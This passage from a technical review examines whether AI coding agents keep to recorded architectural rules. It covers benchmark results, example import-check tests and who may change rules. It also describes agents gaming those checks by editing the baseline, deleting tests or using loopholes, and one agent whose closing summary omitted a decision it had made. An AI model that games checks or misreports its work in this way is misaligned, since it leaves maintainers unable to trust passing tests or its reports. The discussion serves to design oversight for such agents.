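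Timing is a bigger problem, because only 3.8% of the configured repositories in this group had committed their first file before the month in which the agent arrived. In the others, the files can't have influenced the agent's work before someone added them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this probably makes the benefit look smaller than it is, because some teams would have added instructions in response to falling quality. But the configured repositories were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55, and may have had stricter reviews. The researchers recorded only whether configuration was present, so the files may not have contained any architectural rules.

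### Whether more capable models write better-structured code

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that teams with configuration may also have used more capable models, but it isn't clear that this would have helped. *Understanding the Code and Architectural Smells Generated by LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) found that more capable models tend to write more bloated and more tightly coupled code, according to Ghimire and Damian. This happened even when the code worked, and detailed prompts didn't prevent it.

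SlopCodeBench shows different trends for two families of models. The figures are percentages with the plain prompt:

| Model | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9.7 | 73 | 50 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2 | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 | 51 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 49 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 70 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 75 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 76 | 48 |

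OpenAI's later models wrote less eroded and less verbose code, while the scores of Anthropic's models got slightly worse. This doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues, because neither the erosion score nor the verbosity score measures coupling, which is how strongly parts of a program depend on each other. But it suggests that code structure depends on how a developer trains its models as well as on their general ability. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026, so the trends may not have continued.

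### Why the laboratory and field results differ

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies measure different things. Erosion and cognitive complexity describe how complicated the code is inside functions, while Arcan's smells describe how larger parts depend on each other. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules without disturbing the boundaries between them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity also rose in real projects, which is consistent with the first half of that suggestion.

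Human review could explain some of the remaining difference. Nobody corrected the agents' code between stages in SlopCodeBench, whereas maintainers of a public project can reject a change or ask for a better one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with human ones in real projects and found that agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of code quality and maintenance. Reviewers may have helped narrow the gap between agents and people, but showing this would require comparing agents' first drafts with the merged versions.

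No human reviewed the code in Sagenschneider's experiment either, yet after about 60 changes the Spring version had an erosion score of 8.7% with the bare request, far below the 49% to 76% for the models in the table above. Review therefore can't be the whole explanation. Sagenschneider's agent started from an existing, well-organised application, while the agents in SlopCodeBench started from an empty folder. Existing code may give an agent a structure to follow, and it also makes up much of what the score measures. The language and the model were different too, so this comparison doesn't show why the score was lower.

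The same dilution affects the Java study. If a codebase is 12.8% larger six months after adoption than it would otherwise have been, most of its code still predates the agents. Problems that build up slowly might not show for years. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend checking again after at least 12 months and studying new projects, where agents influence the architecture from the start.

### Scores without a recorded intention

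None of these studies measured whether agents followed a decision that someone had recorded. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the dependency structure doesn't capture design intent. In SlopCodeBench, there is no recorded architecture to depart from. Four possible changes to the library project show how little the scores have to do with the `db/` rule:

| Change | Erosion score | Architectural smell | Follows the `db/` rule? |
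|---|---|---|---|
| `reports/monthly.py` imports `psycopg` for one simple query | hardly changes | none | no |
| A function in `db/` grows to 200 lines with many branches | rises | none | yes |
| `db/loans.py` imports from `reports/`, which imports from `db/` | hardly changes | cyclic dependency | yes |
| An agent moves the query from `reports/monthly.py` into an already complex function in `db/` | rises | none | yes |

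The last change repairs a violation but worsens the score. Something similar could happen in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has a separate implementation for each family of models. This duplication gives it a verbosity score of 45%, higher than the agents' average in SlopCodeBench. An agent that added a new family in the same way would be following the project's pattern, but the score would count much of its code as waste.

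Researchers could test whether agents forget or erode recorded decisions over time by adding a few dependency rules to the first stage of each SlopCodeBench problem. An import check like Ghimire and Damian's could count new violations at every later stage. Researchers could keep the rules in an instruction file for half of the runs and state them only once, at the start, for the other half.

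## Turning written rules into automatic checks

An automatic check is a program, such as a test or lint rule, that fails when code breaks a stated rule. Ghimire and Damian used import checks to study other people's projects, but a team can also run them on its own code whenever someone changes it. The result depends only on the code, not on whether a person or an agent wrote it or whether the agent had read AGENTS.md.

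### The `db/` rule as a test

ArchUnit, a library for Java projects, lets developers write architectural rules as unit tests. If the library project were written in Java, the rule for its reports might look like this:

```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..reports..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("psycopg..")
    .because("only db may open database connections (ADR 4)");
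```

The project uses Python, so this test reads the import statements instead:

```python
# tests/test_architecture.py
import ast
from pathlib import Path

BASELINE = Path("tests/known_violations.txt")

def imports_psycopg(file):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            modules = [item.name for item in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
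            modules = [node.module or ""]
        else:
            continue
        if any(m.split(".")[0] == "psycopg" for m in modules):
            return True
    return False

def test_only_db_imports_psycopg():
    found = {str(file)
             for folder in ["routes", "reports"]
             for file in Path(folder).rglob("*.py")
             if imports_psycopg(file)}
    known = set(BASELINE.read_text().split())
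    assert not found - known, (
        f"{sorted(found - known)} must not import psycopg. "
        "Call a function from db/ or add one there. "
        "Reason: doc/arch/adr-004.md")
    assert not known - found, (
        f"Fixed: remove {sorted(known - found)} from {BASELINE}")
```

The file `known_violations.txt` is a baseline, a list of the violations that existed when the team introduced the check. Here it has one line, `reports/yearly.py`. Without the baseline, the test would fail from the first day, and the team would have to move the old query at once or switch the test off. With it, the first assertion fails only if another file imports `psycopg`. The second assertion fails if someone fixes `yearly.py` but leaves it on the list, so the team has to remove outdated exceptions.

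ArchUnit calls this "freezing" a rule. The first run stores all violations, and later runs report only new ones and delete fixed ones from the store. This would also suit unfinished migrations, such as the one away from Material UI.

Suppose an agent now writes `reports/monthly.py` with its own query and runs the tests. The harness adds this output (shortened) to the context:

```
FAILED tests/test_architecture.py::test_only_db_imports_psycopg
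AssertionError: ['reports/monthly.py'] must not import psycopg.
Call a function from db/ or add one there. Reason: doc/arch/adr-004.md
```

With an automatic check, the agent sees the rule and the fix immediately after making a mistake. That timing may help, because compliance in McMillan's trial tended to fall as a session went on.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler describes building an analytics dashboard with agents and hardly any instruction files. About halfway through, Böckeler added dependency rules whose error messages each included a short summary of the layers. The agent broke the rules a handful of times, then corrected its code after reading the messages. This is one developer's experience, with no comparison project.

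Böckeler also needed a rule requiring every new file to be in one of the planned folders, because the agent sometimes created other folders. The library project's test searches only `routes/` and `reports/`, so it would also miss a query in a new `exports/` folder.

A team also has to decide when the check runs. It can run when the agent tries to finish, before each commit, or on a server for every proposed change (continuous integration, or CI). An early check lets the agent repair its work in the same session. *What Actually Anchors an AI Coding Agent*, by uptodata, gives a script that stops Claude Code from finishing while a lint check fails. To avoid an endless loop, the script lets the agent finish on its second attempt even if the error is still there, so the team would still need the check in CI.

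### How ContextCov generates checks

An instruction file may contain dozens of rules, and writing an automatic check for each takes time. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that generates the checks from the file.

ContextCov first splits the file into single rules, keeping the headings above each one. This matters because "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the frontend. A model then rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own, and sorts it into one of four groups. The examples come from the instruction file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

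| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Never compile with `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command before it runs |
| Source code | No unnecessary parentheses around a function's parameter | Searches the parsed code for the pattern |
| Architecture, deterministic | Keep to the layers from `base` to `workbench` | Examines file locations and a graph of the imports |
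| Architecture, semantic | Don't change a component through its storage keys | Asks a language model to judge the change |

Claude Code with Opus 4.5 writes Python checks for the first three groups and tries them on the repository. Developers can read and edit them before use. For the fourth group, Claude Code writes instructions for the judging model, which can only issue warnings because its verdicts are less certain.

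ContextCov intercepts commands by putting a small script named `npm` where the shell finds it before the real program. The script runs the checks, then either prints the violated rule or passes the command to the real `npm`.

Sharma used VS Code to illustrate the method and did not run a benchmark on it. One of the examples also shows how a generated check can go wrong. The instruction file lists four folders inside `workbench/` and describes each. ContextCov turned these descriptions into a check that every file in `workbench/` must be in one of the four folders. In the same example, an agent considers putting a function in `workbench/common/`, where the code that calls it already is. That folder isn't one of the four, so the check would flag existing code there.

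### Compliance with and without the checks

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 Python repositories. The benchmark's versions of these repositories predate instruction files, so a model wrote an AGENTS.md for each repository from its contribution guides, lint settings and build configuration. ContextCov turned the AGENTS.md files into 788 checks, 251 of them architectural.

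GPT-5.2 attempted every task in OpenCode under three conditions, always with AGENTS.md in its context. In the first, it received no feedback about the rules. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 checked the patch against AGENTS.md and criticised the patch. In the third, ContextCov reported failed checks. The second and third conditions allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

| | AGENTS.md only | With critic | With ContextCov |
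|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violations (%) | 67.0 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Final patches the critic found clean (%) | 29.2 | 50.3 | 30.1 |
| Tasks solved (%) | 53.0 | 52.3 | 57.3 |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 328 | 461 | 422 |

The 67.0% is the share of patches that passed every check, not the share of rules that agents followed. The average task came from a repository with about 70 checks. Many of those couldn't apply to a given patch, but an average of 0.62 violations still suggests that GPT-5.2 followed most rules without help.

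The same checks provided the feedback and scored the result, so the rise to 88.3% shows only that an agent can usually make a failing check pass. The final code may still not follow the rules as intended.

By the critic's measure, the checks made almost no difference (29.2% and 30.1%). Sharma takes this to mean that the critic flags different problems from those the checks cover. It could also mean that the checks did little to improve overall adherence to AGENTS.md. A better test would have people judge patches from both conditions without knowing which condition each came from.

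The result for the critic condition is doubtful because the paper reports identical figures for it from the executable checks and from the critic (151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations). Two such different methods are unlikely to match exactly, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. This weakens Sharma's conclusion that criticism from a model does more harm than good.

ContextCov didn't make the agent worse at solving tasks, whereas most models passed fewer tests after SWE-Shield's revision round. ContextCov's gain of 4.3 percentage points over AGENTS.md alone (p = 0.031) is not significant after correction for the three comparisons between conditions.

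The experiment shows less about architecture in particular, because Sharma doesn't report how many architectural violations there were without ContextCov. With ContextCov, all the remaining violations concerned source-code rules, so the agent had fixed every architectural violation that the checks found.

### Whether current models still need checks

*From prompt rules to failing tests* (Glenn Gillen, December 2026) found that current models mostly followed a rule if the instruction file stated it. A model from the previous generation, given the same file, failed to do so almost every time. Gillen had expected to show that agents forget written rules and that only failing checks hold them to an architecture, but the results did not support this.

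The experiment covered a few hundred sessions, with and without checks, using five models from two vendors. Gillen's example project is a small Python service with three layers. Controllers, which handle web requests, may access the code that stores data only through the middle layer.

If the sessions were divided evenly, each combination of model and condition had at most a few dozen. That is enough to distinguish a model that nearly always complies from one that almost never does, but not to measure a failure rate of a few per cent. The project is also small and cleanly layered, so an agent can easily see the pattern. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, recent models such as Claude Opus 5 did worse.

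Gillen now recommends writing the rule down first and adding checks for the boundaries that matter, for four reasons:

- Sessions that broke a rule still passed every functional test and ended with a clean summary.
- Compliance depends on the model, while a check works for any author.
- Every line in an instruction file uses tokens on every request, while a check costs nothing until it runs.
- The rules that agents break are usually the ones nobody wrote down, and a failing check can reveal them.

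The first two follow directly from the experiment. If a team switched to a cheaper or older model, its agent could stop following the rules without the team noticing. The fourth is weaker, because someone has to think of a rule before writing a check for it.

A check doesn't fully replace the instruction. If a team deletes the line about `psycopg` from AGENTS.md, an agent may write the wrong import, fail the test and have to rewrite the report. Gillen suggests putting a rule back in the instruction file if its check keeps failing.

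### The Spec Growth Engine

The `db/` test and ContextCov both check individual rules and allow everything else. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, first version June 2026) proposes describing the whole system and blocking any code that doesn't match the description.

Each part of the system has a file called `SPEC.md`, which states what the part provides, which other parts it may use and which files belong to it. For `reports/`, the main entries might be:

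```
provides:    monthly and yearly loan statistics
depends_on:  db
code:        reports/**/*.py
```

The engine extracts the imports from the code and compares them with these declarations, much as in a reflexion model. This comparison doesn't use a language model. If `reports/monthly.py` imports from `routes/`, the commit fails because that dependency isn't declared for `reports/`.

The comparison covers imports between parts of the project, so it would probably miss `import psycopg`, which refers to an outside library. Nearly a third of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian collected are about outside libraries.

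The design in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) prevents only undeclared differences between the code and `SPEC.md`, though Grabowski writes that it turns drift into "a structural impossibility". An agent can remove such a difference by editing either one. According to Grabowski, a change to `depends_on` needs no human approval, so an agent could add `routes` to the list and keep the import. The team would have a record of the new dependency, but the architecture could still move away from what people intended.

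Grabowski has not tested whether the engine improves agents' work. The June paper only traces an invented online shop through the process. The October companion paper describes three builds of a number-guessing game, one by a person with help from models and two by agents. All three passed the engine's checks, but none was built without the engine for comparison. The same model also wrote and reviewed the work.

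The game does show that passing every check doesn't prove a program meets its written goal. The first version passed 43 tests and all the engine's checks. A model then compared it with the goal and found three gaps. For example, the game was supposed to save nothing between runs, but no test checked this.

### What a passing check leaves open

Automatic checks can cover some architectural rules only partly. Dasith Wijesiriwardena, writing on dasith.me (2026), gives the example of a rule that business code must not depend on how the application stores its data. A program can find a reference to a database library, but it can't tell whether a method's form is based on a database table if the method never mentions the database.

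Wijesiriwardena recommends using a tool to check the factual half of such a rule and a model to assess the other half. The model's findings should start as advice rather than block a change. A person or a separate approval step should decide whether to accept an exception.

Generated checks introduce their own errors. ContextCov's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of the 12 repositories. People examined a random sample of 384 and judged 82.81% correct, so about one in six was a false alarm. A single faulty check can raise hundreds of false alarms, so this rate doesn't show how many of the 788 checks were wrong. The sample also excludes violations that the checks missed. Many of the scripts that Voria and colleagues generated also didn't match the instruction.

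A false alarm can make the code worse. An agent may move a correctly placed file or add a needless layer just to pass the check, and this would raise ContextCov's compliance score. Sharma accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, and interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, the instruction "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Sharma argues that a developer can then make the instruction more precise, but an unattended agent may already have worked around the block.

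Using a model to filter out false alarms helps only a little. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the human verdicts on 85.42% of the sample, compared with 82.81% for a judge that accepted every flagged violation.

Models can also mistake a deliberate decision for a fault. In Böckeler's project, Claude Opus 4.7 received data on how strongly the files depended on each other. One of the biggest problems it named was a component that Böckeler had added on purpose to set up the other components.

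Even a correct check can pass code that defeats the rule's purpose. An agent that reads the error about `monthly.py` could do any of the following, and the library project's test would pass:

- Put the new query in `reports/yearly.py`, which is already in the baseline.
- Install a different database client, which the test doesn't look for.
- Add the general `run(sql)` function to `db/` and write the query in `reports/`.

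ArchUnit's baseline would make the first of these harder, because it records individual violations rather than whole files. Catching the second requires a broader list of forbidden libraries, and only a reviewer is likely to catch the third.

### Who may change a rule

An agent can also make a failing check pass by changing the check. In the library project, it could add `monthly.py` to the baseline or delete the test. Gillen notes that an import check can't stop an agent with shell access from deleting the check's configuration.

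Böckeler deliberately allowed some changes of this kind. An agent could slightly raise a limit, such as the maximum file length, if it judged refactoring unnecessary. Agents often raised the limit on a function's complexity, but suggested good refactorings whenBöckeler pressed them. Only that limit's error message lacked an explanation that raising the limit should be a rare exception. Böckeler found the list of exceptions a good place to start a code review.

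Established projects have procedures for human contributors that also suit agents. Apache Flink, a data-processing system, uses ArchUnit to freeze existing violations. According to Apache Flink's *flink-architecture-tests*, a contributor who causes a new violation should first try to rework the change. If they think the rule is wrong, they should open an issue so that others can improve the rule. To accept the violation, they have to turn on a setting, rerun the tests and turn the setting off again.

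An agent could follow those steps too, so someone has to review the result. In a 2022 GitHub discussion, a maintainer of the Java tool Checkstyle asked for every baseline change to be included in the pull request, where maintainers could approve it. The library project could require a named person's approval for changes to the test, the baseline, AGENTS.md and the ADRs. AGENTS.md is especially sensitive if the project uses ContextCov, because editing a rule there also produces a new check. Sharma recommends guarding instruction files as carefully as the files that control automated builds.

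Grabowski sets out the most detailed division of authority. By default, only a person can approve changes to the general architecture file or to a promise that other parts rely on. An agent that needs such a change can file a request, which has no effect until a person accepts it. If the person rejects it, they can record the reason as an ADR so that the next agent doesn't ask again. An agent may also request a waiver, a temporary permission to break a rule. Only a person can grant a waiver, and it must have a named owner and an expiry date. Once it expires, the engine blocks further work. A baseline doesn't expire, so `yearly.py` could stay in the library project's list for years.

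In Grabowski's unsupervised mode, a model makes some of these decisions and a person reviews them afterwards, so the reviewer needs a complete record. In the guessing game, the model accepted a change to a promise that another part relied on, but this decision was missing from the run's closing summary. A later check found it in the engine's records, and Grabowski has since corrected the summary.

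A team also has to retire rules it no longer wants. Suppose the library project's developers set up the read-only copy of the database and decide that reports may query it directly. They should make these edits in one change:

1. Add ADR 9, which allows direct queries to the copy and explains why.
2. Mark ADR 4 as superseded by ADR 9.
3. Rewrite the line in AGENTS.md.
4. Remove `reports` from the folders in the test, `reports/yearly.py` from the baseline and ADR 4 from the error message.

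If the team changes the decision in ADR 4 but forgets to update the line in AGENTS.md, nothing will fail, and agents will keep following the old rule. A test they forget to update will fail the first time someone adds a direct query to a new report. Its failure message refers to ADR 4, so whoever investigates will find that the decision has changed.

The new rule is harder to check than the old one, because an import of `psycopg` doesn't show which database the code connects to. The team could enforce it outside the code by giving the reports a database account that can read only the copy.
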